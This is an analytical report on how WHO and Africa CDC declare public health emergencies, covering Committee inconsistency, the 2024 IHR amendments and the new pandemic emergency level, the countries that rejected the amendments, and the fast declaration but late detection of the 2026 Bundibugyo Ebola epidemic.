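On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a public health emergency of continental security. The African Union had made the agency autonomous and given it this power in 2022. Tedros declared the second mpox PHEIC the following day.

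*From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 paper that favours the new power, calls it a pivotal development and contrasts it with WHO's committees, which have been criticised for their membership, deliberations and use of the criteria. A regional body can consider an epidemic that is grave for its members but of little concern elsewhere. It also gives affected countries a second way to seek an emergency declaration when WHO hesitates. After a regional declaration, WHO would have to explain why it had not declared an emergency itself, which it did not have to do in June 2014.

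The events of August 2024 are weak evidence for this last effect. Tedros had announced on 7 August that he would convene a Committee, so WHO's process had begun before the African declaration. That declaration may have made it harder for the Committee to refuse, but it came only one day before WHO's and cannot have saved much time.

WHO and Africa CDC differed more over when to end the mpox emergency. WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, while Africa CDC kept its own until January 2026. SSHAP's *African concerns are global concerns*, a commentary from a network of social scientists who work on emergencies, asks whose priorities decide what counts as a global concern, since emergency status affects where money goes. If the regional emergency continues after the global one ends, African governments can at least tell donors that the work is unfinished, though donors may not listen.

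In an essay summarised in Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?*, global health law researcher Roojin Habibi argues that regional alerts offer Africa more agency and self-reliance but also have pitfalls in a fragmented system. One is confusion, since a health minister who receives two alarms, each with its own advice and end date, has to work out which one matters. Another is that a second declaration does not bring more money or vaccines, and neither body has enough of its own for a large response.

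Africa CDC's power to declare an emergency is also even less clearly defined than WHO's. Under its statute, the agency declares an emergency in close consultation with the affected states, but the statute does not define such an emergency or list criteria. In 2024 a group of 20 advisers wrote their own definition: a significant event that poses a risk to other countries and needs immediate action across the continent. They also drew up criteria in nine areas, including public fear and economic impact. "Significant" is a less demanding standard than WHO's "extraordinary", and considering economic effects openly is more honest than doing so quietly. But the next group of advisers could write a different list, and Africa CDC might then reproduce the inconsistency it was partly meant to correct.

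In August 2024 Clark and other former members of the Independent Panel asked WHO, Africa CDC and the funders for one coordinated and transparent plan. The following month Africa CDC and WHO's African office published a joint plan, which shows that coordination is possible. The timing of the declarations was only part of the difficulty. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Mpox*, a case study based on interviews and research funding data, found that competing health priorities, missing evidence and relations between institutions all affected the speed of the response.

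### "Already acting too late"

In October 2026, Clark and her colleagues on the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which describes how mpox, after five decades of neglect, became an epidemic in 82 countries. They warn that a world unable to manage known diseases will not be ready for an unknown one, and call for investment in neglected diseases that could cause epidemics.

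At the report's launch, Clark said that by the time anyone declares a public health emergency, the world is "already acting too late for so many people" (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*). Els Torreele, who wrote the report, called a declaration a failure to stop an outbreak when and where it occurred. She accepted that it remains important to say when an outbreak is out of control, but thought it wasteful and expensive to do so at that stage. She said there were warnings throughout 2023, but nobody really listened until August 2024. She and Clark would rather pay for primary health care, local research and communities that can detect and report outbreaks themselves.

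This is partly true by definition. An outbreak that a village clinic stops in its first week never endangers another country, so it never becomes a PHEIC. Every PHEIC therefore begins with something that prevention missed, and the list of PHEICs cannot show how well prevention works because it leaves out the successes.

A declaration can still come early enough to be useful. The IHR allow one as soon as there is a risk of spread, and in West Africa most of the cases were still to come when Chan declared the emergency. In the panel's own example, the main failure was in sharing vaccine. Tedros declared the first mpox emergency about two months after the epidemic reached Europe, and Congo still received none. An earlier declaration would not have fixed that. The panel's argument is better read as a case for spending more on detection and prevention than as a case against declaring emergencies.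 Resources did follow the second declaration, and people would lose that support if declarations ended before the clinics exist.

### Two studies of the Committees' statements

Individual cases can mislead, because a critic can always choose two that clash. Mullen and colleagues tried to examine the whole record. They collected the official statements from 66 Committee meetings between April 2009 and February 2020. The meetings covered nine events:

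| Event | Meetings |
| --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza | 9 |
| MERS | 10 |
| Polio | 22 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 9 |
| Zika | 5 |
| Yellow fever | 2 |
| Ebola, Équateur province | 1 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 6 |
| COVID-19 | 2 |

They started from the legal definition and recorded which of its three conditions the Committee gave or implied as a reason in each statement, and the wording it used. They also recorded five other considerations: sustained spread in a community, gaps in knowledge or experience, approaching mass gatherings, a threat to eradication, and a difficult setting for the response. For each event, they noted when the authorities detected it, when the Committee first met, how many countries it had affected and how deadly it was. They left out press conferences because the information that comes out of them depends on what journalists ask.

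They found considerable inconsistency in how the committees used every one of the conditions.

- **Extraordinary event.** Poor knowledge of the virus helped to make H1N1 and Zika extraordinary. The committees on MERS and COVID-19 never used the word for their events, although both viruses were new.
- **International spread.** Some committees accepted a risk of spread, and others seemed to want spread that had already happened. The pilgrimage to Mecca counted as a risk for polio but not for MERS.
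- **Coordinated response.** For H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa, the need for coordination was enough. In Équateur in 2018, the Committee said that the entire international community should support the response but advised against a PHEIC because the existing response was "rapid and comprehensive".

The committees also did not always require all three conditions. The first Zika statement mentioned neither a risk to other countries nor a need for a coordinated response, but the Committee still advised declaring a PHEIC. In 2016 the yellow fever Committee mentioned a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but it advised against declaring one.

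On the day of the Zika declaration, Chan told the press that the clusters were an extraordinary event, threatened other parts of the world and needed a coordinated response, but this reasoning was missing from the document that the researchers coded. As they acknowledge, committees may have discussed an outbreak more clearly than they wrote about it. The 66 statements are also far from being 66 separate tests of how committees reason, because a third of them are about polio.

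Hemmat and colleagues extended the record to November 2023, with 101 statements on ten events, seven of which became PHEICs. They worked inductively, taking their categories from the text rather than from a fixed list of criteria. One author coded every statement by hand, and all three then agreed on the themes. The study ends before the second mpox declaration.

They confirmed the earlier finding that committees applied the criteria inconsistently. They also found that committees gave reasons from outside the IHR. In January 2023 the Committee on COVID-19 supported keeping the PHEIC partly to "maintain global attention" on the disease. During the West African Ebola epidemic, another committee advised heads of state to continue addressing their nations.

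The other two findings are more encouraging. Since COVID-19, committees have done more to explain how an event meets the three conditions, and their statements have become more detailed and better organised. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 since. The first, in 2009, had 217. Even for COVID-19, the Committee did not go through all three conditions until it advised ending the emergency in May 2023. The mpox Committee of 2022 was the first to discuss each condition properly when considering a declaration, but it did not go through them again when it advised ending that emergency.

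Because only one person did the coding, readers cannot tell whether a second coder would have found the same themes. The two studies also disagree about an important document, the first H1N1 statement. Mullen and colleagues count it as having met all three conditions, including an extraordinary event, while Hemmat and colleagues find no explicit mention of "extraordinary" in it. The earlier team, Mullen's, probably accepted implied reasons. Both teams may be right by their own rules, but the statement was not clear enough for two careful teams to read it the same way.

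The studies largely agree that WHO should adopt a standard interpretation of the conditions and that each Committee should publish its evidence on each condition. Mullen and colleagues would also add legal experts to the Committees, which had none, and train members in the IHR. None of these changes requires the numerical criteria that Durrheim and his co-authors want.

### Flexible judgement and its limits

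Neither study measured whether governments or the public trusted WHO less, so neither can directly show whether inconsistency damages its credibility even when a decision comes at the right time. The argument that it does has to rest on how declarations work. A PHEIC persuades people only if they can infer something from it, and they also infer something when WHO declines to declare one. If a committee can call an outbreak extraordinary, acknowledge that it has spread abroad, ask for more international help and still advise against an emergency, governments can no longer infer from its refusal that the risk is low. They also learn less from the next declaration, because nobody knows why that outbreak qualified and the earlier one didn't.

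Outsiders then supply their own, usually political, explanations. A *Lancet* editorial, quoted by Durrheim and co-authors, said of the June 2019 decision that the Committee seemed to have favoured "local protectiveness over global galvanising". Africa CDC's power to declare emergencies itself is a more concrete sign of distrust, though anger over access to vaccines during COVID-19 was at least as important a reason for creating it.

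There is still a serious case for flexible judgement. A general test lets WHO respond to unforeseen events, and a Committee that had demanded proof in February 2016 would have waited ten weeks to warn pregnant women about Zika. MERS and Zika were also different dangers, and ten events over 14 years are too few to produce settled precedents, especially when each Committee has different members.

Some discretion to hold back is also useful because the definition is very broad, though the text does not clearly provide for it. Read literally, the definition would probably have covered MERS, yellow fever and the Équateur outbreak as well as the seven events that became PHEICs, so every event that reached a Committee would have been an emergency. Governments that had trouble taking a PHEIC seriously in January 2020 are unlikely to have taken it more seriously if there had been more PHEICs.

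But this justifies different answers only if the Committee explains them. It can say that MERS is dangerous but spreads poorly outside hospitals, and that it will advise declaring a PHEIC if that changes. If it fears border closures, it can say so openly, so that others can dispute the fear. The 2022 mpox statement included most of this kind of explanation, although that decision was the most divided of all, and Tedros remained free to decide. Unexplained inconsistency is a separate fault from bad timing and is much easier to correct.

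## The 2024 amendments and the new pandemic emergency level

When governments amended the IHR after COVID-19, they left the three conditions for a PHEIC unchanged and gave future committees no guidance on how to interpret them. They did add a higher level of alert. Since September 2025, the Director-General has been able to declare a *pandemic emergency*, which ranks above an ordinary PHEIC. The change responds to early 2020, when many governments waited for the word "pandemic" although WHO had already declared a PHEIC, then its highest level of alert.

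Talks on the 2024 amendments nearly collapsed, according to *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025). States had proposed more than 300 amendments, covering 33 existing articles and six new ones. Negotiations began in November 2022, and the World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, in the last hours of its annual meeting. Of the two lawyers, Gostin sat on the committee that reviewed the proposals and Phelan advised member states, so their account is well informed but not independent.

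### What counts as a pandemic emergency

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), the resolution that adopted the amendments, defines a pandemic emergency as a kind of PHEIC. An event therefore has to meet both the ordinary PHEIC definition and all of the stricter tests.

| | Ordinary PHEIC | Pandemic emergency |
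| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Any health hazard | A communicable disease |
| Spread | A risk to other countries | Wide spread to and within several countries, or a high risk of it |
| Health systems | No test | Demand beyond what those countries' health systems can handle, or a high risk of it |
| Disruption | No test | Substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or a high risk of it |
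| Response | Potentially requires a coordinated international response | Requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society |

A chemical or radioactive release can therefore be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Spread "to and within" several countries presumably means that the disease must be spreading inside those countries, or be likely to, and that a few imported cases are not enough.

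The tests for health systems and disruption depend partly on severity, which phase 6 of the influenza scale left out in 2009. A virus that infected people everywhere but sent few of them to hospital should therefore not qualify. H1N1 would have been a hard case in June 2009, because it had spread widely but most patients recovered without treatment. The Fineberg committee had wanted to keep severity out of the definition of a pandemic because solid data on it arrive late.

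The words "high risk of" partly solve that problem. Suppose a new virus has infected 500 people in two countries, spreads before symptoms appear and puts a fifth of patients in hospital. Hospitals elsewhere are not yet strained and trade is normal. The Director-General could still declare a pandemic emergency that day, on the grounds that wide spread, overwhelmed hospitals and serious disruption are all highly likely. The criterion on the response does not include those words, but this need not delay the declaration, because rapid action can be required now to prevent harm later.

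The definition gives no probability for "high risk" and no number for "several countries", so advisers who could not agree on what was "extraordinary" may also disagree about what is "high". On 30 January 2020 the Emergency Committee still believed that countries could interrupt the spread of COVID-19. It would have struggled to conclude that hospitals in many countries were at high risk of being overwhelmed, so a pandemic emergency declaration would probably have come some weeks after the PHEIC. The Assembly asked the Director-General to develop a method for assessing risk at both levels, in consultation with member states. A good method could narrow these disagreements without another amendment.

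### What the higher level sets off

Under the new Article 12(4 bis), the Director-General first determines that an event is a PHEIC, then considers the same factors to decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The Director-General can make both decisions on the same day.

Under the IHR, a pandemic emergency adds almost nothing to a PHEIC except the name. The temporary recommendations are the same non-binding advice, and WHO's duties to help countries obtain vaccines and medicines begin with any PHEIC.

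The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, would give the pandemic emergency level more practical effect. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as donations. But countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex with the detailed terms, which also covers how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens. The annex was still unfinished in early December 2026. For now, declaring a pandemic emergency would mainly be a stronger warning. WHO first applied the definition of a pandemic emergency to the Ebola epidemic of May 2026 and found that it did not qualify.

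If the agreement takes effect, a declaration will determine where large quantities of vaccine go, as phase 6 did in 2009. Governments and manufacturers would then have a strong interest in whether an event meets the definition.

### The lower alert that countries turned down

Many reformers had asked for an extra level below the PHEIC. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel wanted one in 2015, and so did the Emergency Committee on COVID-19 in January 2020. Phelan and Gostin report that the independent committee overseeing WHO's emergency programme later recommended a graded PHEIC. A WHO working group suggested that member states discuss intermediate and regional alerts. According to the development news site Devex, it also suggested a new acronym because people sometimes pronounce "PHEIC" like "fake".

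Several countries then proposed a regional emergency, which the Director-General or the head of one of WHO's regional offices could declare. Another proposal was an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still called for WHO's recommendations. A lower level was still under discussion at the negotiators' fifth meeting, where WHO staff briefed them on a "public health alert – PHEIC – pandemic continuum", with criteria for each stage. The final text included only the PHEIC and the pandemic level. In July 2025, Algeria's health ministry wrote to WHO to welcome an "early warning mechanism prior to the declaration of a PHEIC", apparently unaware that the lower level had been dropped.

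The main argument for a lower alert is timing. An Emergency Committee unsure about a PHEIC could still support a formal warning, as it could have done in January 2020 under the three-level scheme of Durrheim and his co-authors. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* summarises further benefits listed by the committee that reviewed the IHR after COVID-19. Countries could match their preparations to the level of risk, funding could start sooner, and affected governments might be more open if an alert did not carry the threat of travel restrictions.

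The last of these benefits would matter most, since fear of restrictions helped delay the Ebola declaration in 2014, but it is also the most doubtful. Senegal closed its border with Guinea in March 2014, more than four months before WHO declared the emergency, so neighbouring countries might well close their borders in response to a lower alert too.

The same review committee had reservations. According to Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies?*, its chair, Lothar Wieler, told the World Health Assembly in 2020 that governments first had to fully understand what a PHEIC meant and entailed. Clare Wenham and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2021 that an intermediate level could further fragment global health. In 2023, the committee that reviewed the proposed amendments repeated this concern and asked what a regional alert would add in practice, since Directors-General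 had already declared PHEICs for outbreaks largely confined to one region.

Governments might also ignore the lower levels. Phelan and Gostin write that WHO's failure to call COVID-19 a pandemic in early 2020 contributed to delays in national responses. If governments will wait for the word "pandemic" when the highest formal alarm is already in force, they will find it even easier to wait during an officially minor alert.

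More levels would also mean more boundaries to argue over. Countries argued over phase 6 in 2009, and Emergency Committees have applied even the single threshold for a PHEIC inconsistently.

These are good objections to a lower alert that comes without instructions. They are weaker if governments agree beforehand what they will do at each level, because governments then have less reason to wait. They also apply to the pandemic emergency level that countries did add, since countries can dispute where it begins and it gives governments a reason to treat an ordinary PHEIC as minor.

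### Openness, supplies and money

The amendments make some of WHO's work easier to check. When announcing a decision, the Director-General must now tell all countries who sat on the Emergency Committee as well as what it advised, and later publish this information. WHO resisted naming the members during the H1N1 pandemic. The Director-General must also provide the evidence behind the temporary recommendations. This requirement doesn't cover the decision to declare a PHEIC, so a Committee can still advise for or against one without explaining how the event meets or fails to meet each condition.

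The amendments encourage earlier sharing of information by changing "may" in the 2005 text to "should" in two places. A country that knows too little to complete the Annex 2 chart "should" now keep WHO informed, and WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows if a country declines its help with a serious risk. Neither change creates a firm obligation, but both make withholding information a little harder to justify.

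Each country must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the rules. Before the amendments, countries needed only a contact office, which often had little influence over other parts of government.

For poorer countries, the amendments did more to establish principles than to provide money. The IHR now promote "equity and solidarity". After any PHEIC declaration, WHO must assess which medical products countries need and whether they can get and afford them, publish the results, and work to remove barriers to access. If countries ask, it must also help them expand production and spread it across more regions. Governments have to support this work only "subject to applicable law and available resources", so most of the responsibility falls on WHO, which doesn't make vaccines itself.

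Low- and middle-income countries wanted a new fund to pay for laboratories, surveillance and the other capacities the IHR require. The United States and some other wealthy countries resisted, according to the website Think Global Health. The compromise was a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which analyses gaps in funding, helps countries find existing sources and tries to attract new money. The amount it raises will depend on donors.

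A new committee of all States Parties will oversee implementation and meet at least every two years. Phelan and Gostin call it the first mechanism in the IHR for compliance by governments. The World Health Assembly required it to be "non-adversarial, non-punitive", though the United States and the European Union had wanted something stronger.

The Director-General has as much discretion as before. Article 12(4) still doesn't rank its factors. The Independent Panel had urged precaution when a pathogen is new, but the article doesn't require it. Nobody can force a country to share data or follow advice.

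The amendments also do little to protect countries from being penalized for honest reporting. In the preface to WHO's *Report of the Review Committee regarding amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2023), the committee's chair, Patrick Amoth, and vice-chair, Juan José Gómez Camacho, called the incentives in the IHR "misaligned" because countries that report quickly sometimes suffer unjust travel and trade restrictions. The final text lets the Director-General help the countries concerned discuss such restrictions, but it provides no compensation or sanctions.

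### Which countries rejected the amendments

Amendments to the IHR bind every State Party that does not opt out. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the 2024 amendments or enter reservations, according to South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries. Eleven governments rejected them.

| Country | Stated reason |
| --- | --- |
| Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines | Domestic approval was not complete |
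| United States | Sovereignty, free speech, privacy and WHO's exposure to political influence |
| Argentina | A review of the legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
| Israel | "The continuation of the current circumstances" |
| Italy | None in its letter |

The seven countries in the first row mostly needed more time. In 2022 the Assembly had cut the period for opting out of future amendments from 18 months to ten, so that changes could take effect sooner. Ten months was too short for some parliaments to approve the amendments, so governments that supported the package had to reject it formally until they had approval.

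Few states filed reservations. Switzerland entered one on the new duty to address misinformation, citing freedom of expression. The Holy See reserved its position on the financial mechanism and on how WHO settles disputes. Eight other countries, including France and South Africa, asked for up to a year more to adjust their laws.

The United States was the most important opponent. Its opposition was unexpected, because its own proposals in January 2022 had started the process and it was a vice-chair of the negotiations. By July 2025, a new administration was taking the country out of WHO. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), claimed that the new rules would give WHO the "ability to order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures". In a joint statement published by HHS, Health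 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio added that the text was vague, would compel countries to adopt digital health documents, and did too little about political influence on WHO, most notably from China.

The claim about lockdowns is false. The IHR define recommendations as "non-binding advice" and recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), a FactCheck.org article, quotes several specialists in health law who reject the claim. One of them, Gian Luca Burci, noted that several countries closed their borders or locked down during COVID-19 although WHO was not recommending it. Another, Ayelet Berman, said that countries may keep using paper certificates.

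Tedros replied that WHO had never had the power to mandate lockdowns and that member states themselves, including the United States, had negotiated and adopted the amendments (Cullinan, 2025, *WHO's Tedros*). The British government, which accepted all the amendments, took the same view. Dalton (2025), in *International Health Regulations amendments*, told Parliament that no proposal during the talks would have let WHO impose domestic decisions on the United Kingdom. Slovakia's government, however, had complained in November 2023 that several proposals, as first submitted, would conflict with the country's constitution and sovereignty.

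Kennedy's better argument was that countries would find many of the provisions hard to resist in practice even though, as he conceded, they were non-binding. Berman agrees that a government that ignores WHO's recommendations may face criticism at home and abroad. But that pressure is the only influence a PHEIC has ever had, and it existed before the amendments. The complaint about China is also partly fair, because WHO still cannot force a government to hand over information. Rejecting the amendments doesn't fix that, and a stronger power to compel disclosure would have intruded further on the sovereignty that Kennedy and Rubio wanted to protect.

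The rejections have little immediate legal effect. These countries remain under the earlier version of the IHR, and since every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, they would still receive a declaration and its recommendations. The political loss is greater, because the higher emergency level is meant to produce a joint response and the United States has formally refused to recognise it.

### A higher alarm for a complaint about lateness

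Critics usually complained that WHO declared emergencies too late, and adding a level above the PHEIC cannot make the PHEIC come sooner. The higher level would not have shortened the 139 days before the declaration for West Africa or the 350 days for eastern Congo. The Congo epidemic would probably never have qualified for it.

The choice makes more sense as a response to COVID-19. Governments lost far more time in February 2020, after the PHEIC, than WHO lost in the eight days before it. A second, higher-level declaration in early or mid-February might have prompted some of them to act sooner. But the Director-General would have had to be willing to act on "high risk" while there were still few cases abroad, and governments would have had to respond to the word "pandemic". The evidence from March 2020 that they respond to the word is weak. Agreed actions at each level would be a more reliable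 remedy, but the IHR still don't contain them.

The new level may also make an ordinary PHEIC easier to declare, an effect its supporters did not emphasise. A PHEIC is no longer the highest level of alert, so a hesitant Committee can advise declaring one while making clear that it sees no pandemic emergency. This is close to the intermediate alert that members wanted in January 2020. If Directors-General use it this way, declarations could come earlier. But governments may also be more likely to ignore an ordinary PHEIC now that a higher level exists, particularly governments far from the outbreak.

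An early action alert would have addressed late declarations more directly, but only if officials were willing to use it, and WHO's staff might not have been in June 2014. Governments would also have been less comfortable with it, because lower alerts would be frequent and many countries could expect to be the subject of one, while pandemic emergencies should be rare. That may help explain why countries could agree on a higher level but not a lower one. In 2027 the Assembly is due to review how the amended rules are working, and supporters of an earlier alert can propose it again then.

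## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic: a fast declaration after late detection

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over an Ebola epidemic in Uganda and in Ituri, a war-torn province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It was his first emergency declaration under the amended IHR, which had been in force for eight months. He made it two days after a laboratory identified the virus and before any Emergency Committee had met, but the virus had been spreading since about February. By 2 December it had killed 6,209 people in Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

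Bundibugyo virus is related to the Zaire species that caused the West African epidemic. Before 2026 it had caused only two known outbreaks, both small, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012. There was no licensed vaccine or treatment for it.

### From the alert to the declaration

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 May | WHO learns of a deadly unexplained illness in Mongbwalu, in Ituri |
| 15 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa finds Bundibugyo virus in eight of 13 samples; Congo declares an outbreak and Uganda confirms its first case |
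| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC |
| 19 May | The Emergency Committee meets for the first time and agrees |
| 22 May | Tedros issues temporary recommendations |
| 27 August | Uganda's outbreak ends |
| 18 November | Tedros keeps the PHEIC in force after the Committee's third meeting |

The declaration came two days after the laboratory's result. This decision delay was as short as for H1N1 in 2009 and far shorter than for COVID-19 or Ebola in West Africa. Measured from the first warning, the delay was 12 days in 2026 and 13 in 2009.

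The ten days before the laboratory result are easier to criticise. Think Global Health (2026) reports that WHO officials heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May but waited for confirmatory tests before announcing it. Some critics thought WHO was too slow to share the news. Zabré (2026), in *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, argues that there were already warning signs but nobody put them together quickly enough. These signs included a surge of illness in Mongbwalu, deaths among health workers, and heavy movement across the Ugandan border.

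Zabré, who works on surveillance at Africa CDC, also proposes his own analytical system as a remedy but doesn't test whether it would have been faster. Still, the point about the signs is fair. Several health workers dying of an unexplained illness strongly suggests Ebola or something like it, and Chan had declared the Zika emergency on a suspicion.

### The Director-General's reasons

By 16 May Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, in at least three health zones (the districts into which Congo divides its health care). Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other. Both patients had travelled from Congo, with no apparent link to each other.

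Tedros went through the three conditions for a PHEIC one at a time, which Emergency Committees had often failed to do. For international spread, he cited the outbreak's spread to Kampala. For a coordinated response, he cited the need to determine the outbreak's size and expand control efforts. Most of his argument was about why the event was extraordinary. At least four health workers had died with symptoms suggesting haemorrhagic fever, large numbers of people were moving around a conflict zone, and no vaccine was available.

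WHO also inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than testing had shown, because eight of the first 13 samples were positive. Thirteen samples are very few, but the inference was right. Three days after the declaration, WHO reported 51 confirmed and almost 600 suspected cases in Congo.

Tedros therefore counted missing information as a reason to declare, as the Zika Committee had done in 2016.

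The speed of the declaration caused one small error. WHO's first statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, but a second test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The argument for a PHEIC didn't depend on that case.

### Declaring before the Committee met

Tedros could declare the emergency under Article 12(2) before consulting the Committee because both affected countries agreed that there was one. He still consulted the Committee afterwards, and on 19 May its members agreed that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, since WHO rated the risk as high in the region and low globally.

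A committee that meets after a declaration is a weaker check than one that meets before it. The Ebola committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision" (Anderson, 2026, *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*, Health Policy Watch). Members who disagreed would have had to contradict the Director-General in public, two days into an Ebola emergency. The evidence in this case gave them little reason to disagree, but in a closer case the order of events could matter.

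Outside experts seemed untroubled by the procedure. Science Media Centre Spain's *The WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak* collected reactions from three infectious disease specialists. One of them, Vinod Balasubramaniam, called the declaration scientifically justified, and none objected to its timing. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, praised the declaration's "swiftness" and "procedural grounding". The most prominent critic, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros answered that WHO supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it.

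Skipping the Committee probably saved only about two days, because the members met on 19 May and agreed at once. Consulting them first could have taken even less time, since in 2009 Chan convened her Committee by telephone and declared a PHEIC the same day.

The agreement of both governments mattered more. Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness in assessing the risk", whereas in June 2014 WHO staff had feared that even convening a committee might look hostile to Guinea. The case shows that a Director-General can cut the decision delay to two days when the affected countries cooperate, but not what happens when they don't.

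### Three months without detection

Investigators first traced the outbreak to a nurse in the city of Bunia, whose case dates from 24 April. Later estimates put the start earlier. By late May the US CDC had put the first case at around 1 April, and the Red Cross thought three of its workers had caught the virus in late March. In August Mohamed Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, said that genetic sequencing placed the start in February, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026).

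Researchers approximate such dates by comparing virus samples from different patients and estimating how long the virus needed to build up the differences between them. A start in February means detection took 11 to 15 weeks, about as long as the 86 days in West Africa, so twelve years of reform had not sped up detection, although they had made the declaration much faster.

The outbreak was also larger when officials announced it than any of the five earlier Ebola outbreaks Think Global Health compared it with. The 246 suspected cases were five times the number in WHO's first announcement about the West African outbreak.

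The most discussed cause of the late detection is the test that the provincial laboratory in Bunia used. Xpert, an automated test, looks for the genetic material of the Zaire species and cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, so the samples that health workers collected on 5 May came back negative (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026, *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*). A busy clinic could easily read that result as ruling out Ebola, when it ruled out only the Zaire species. The only laboratory in the country that could test for Bundibugyo was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away.

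This gap in testing was foreseeable. *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (Nachega, Mbala-Kingebeni and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers designed most point-of-care tests to detect the Zaire species because it had caused most outbreaks. Tests that detect every species of Ebola exist, but few have been through field trials and approval. Influenza planners made a similar mistake before 2009 by preparing for the virus they already feared.

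Even so, a better test in Bunia would have brought confirmation forward by about ten days at most, because the false negatives on record date from 5 May. For the two months or more before that, the main problem was that nobody suspected Ebola. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri, and health workers treated patients for those diseases. Fighting had also driven more than 100,000 people from their homes, including some health workers.

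Better tests alone would not have ended the delays in diagnosis after May either. By late June Congo had expanded its laboratories, but MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) reported that patients still had trouble getting a timely diagnosis. It attributed this to problems with sample transport and a shortage of trained staff, as well as to the tests.

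### Four earlier clusters

Bhadelia and her co-authors run BEACON, a Boston University surveillance programme that collects outbreak reports from local media and officials. They looked back through its reports from March and April and found four clusters of illness in the wider region that resembled Ebola.

| Reported | Place | Patients | Test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case | Never published |
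| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, Congo | One death, several others with similar symptoms | Negative for Ebola, unofficially |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | 35 ill, five of whom died | Negative for Ebola and more than 200 pathogens |
| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola and three other viruses |

A team investigated in each of the four places, but nobody has publicly identified the cause. The obvious suspicion is that some of these patients had Bundibugyo virus and the tests missed it.

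Bhadelia and colleagues do not go that far. They write that common local diseases usually explain such clusters, and that the one in Kasaï was far from the others. The Burundi cluster stopped growing on its own. Undiagnosed clusters are common in the region, so the start of the Bundibugyo outbreak was "an anomaly only in the fact that cases continued to grow". They want the authorities to reopen the four investigations and publish the results.

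The study doesn't report how many such clusters appear in an ordinary spring, so readers can't tell whether four in just over six weeks is unusual. If it is normal, an official in March couldn't have known which cluster would become an epidemic. Declaring an emergency over each one would have produced a string of false alarms. Sending every negative sample to a laboratory that can detect all the Ebola species would have been much cheaper and might have found the virus weeks earlier.

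### From eight confirmed cases to 12,550

The epidemic is now the second largest Ebola outbreak on record, after West Africa's. For Congo, the 1 June count comes from Think Global Health and the 1 July count from Zabré. The August count comes from *Notes from the Field* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US CDC's response team, and the September count from *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* (Osborne, Vandi and colleagues, 2026). The other figures are WHO's, including those for November (WHO, 2026).

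| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | New cases per day since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May | 8 | 80 (suspected) | – |
| 1 June | 321 | 48 | 20 |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 | 38 |
| 21 August | 5,458 | 2,606 | 78 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 74 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

Some of the early growth in case counts came from wider testing. Since August the daily number of new cases has fallen slightly, but transmission remains high. Cases also reached Kenya and Nigeria. By mid-November, health officials in both countries were counting the 42 days without a new case that mark the end of an outbreak.

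Even if all 246 suspected cases in May were real, only about 2% of the epidemic's reported cases came before the declaration, compared with 6% in West Africa and more than 70% in the eastern Congo epidemic of 2018 to 2020. By that measure the declaration came very early, but the epidemic still grew very large.

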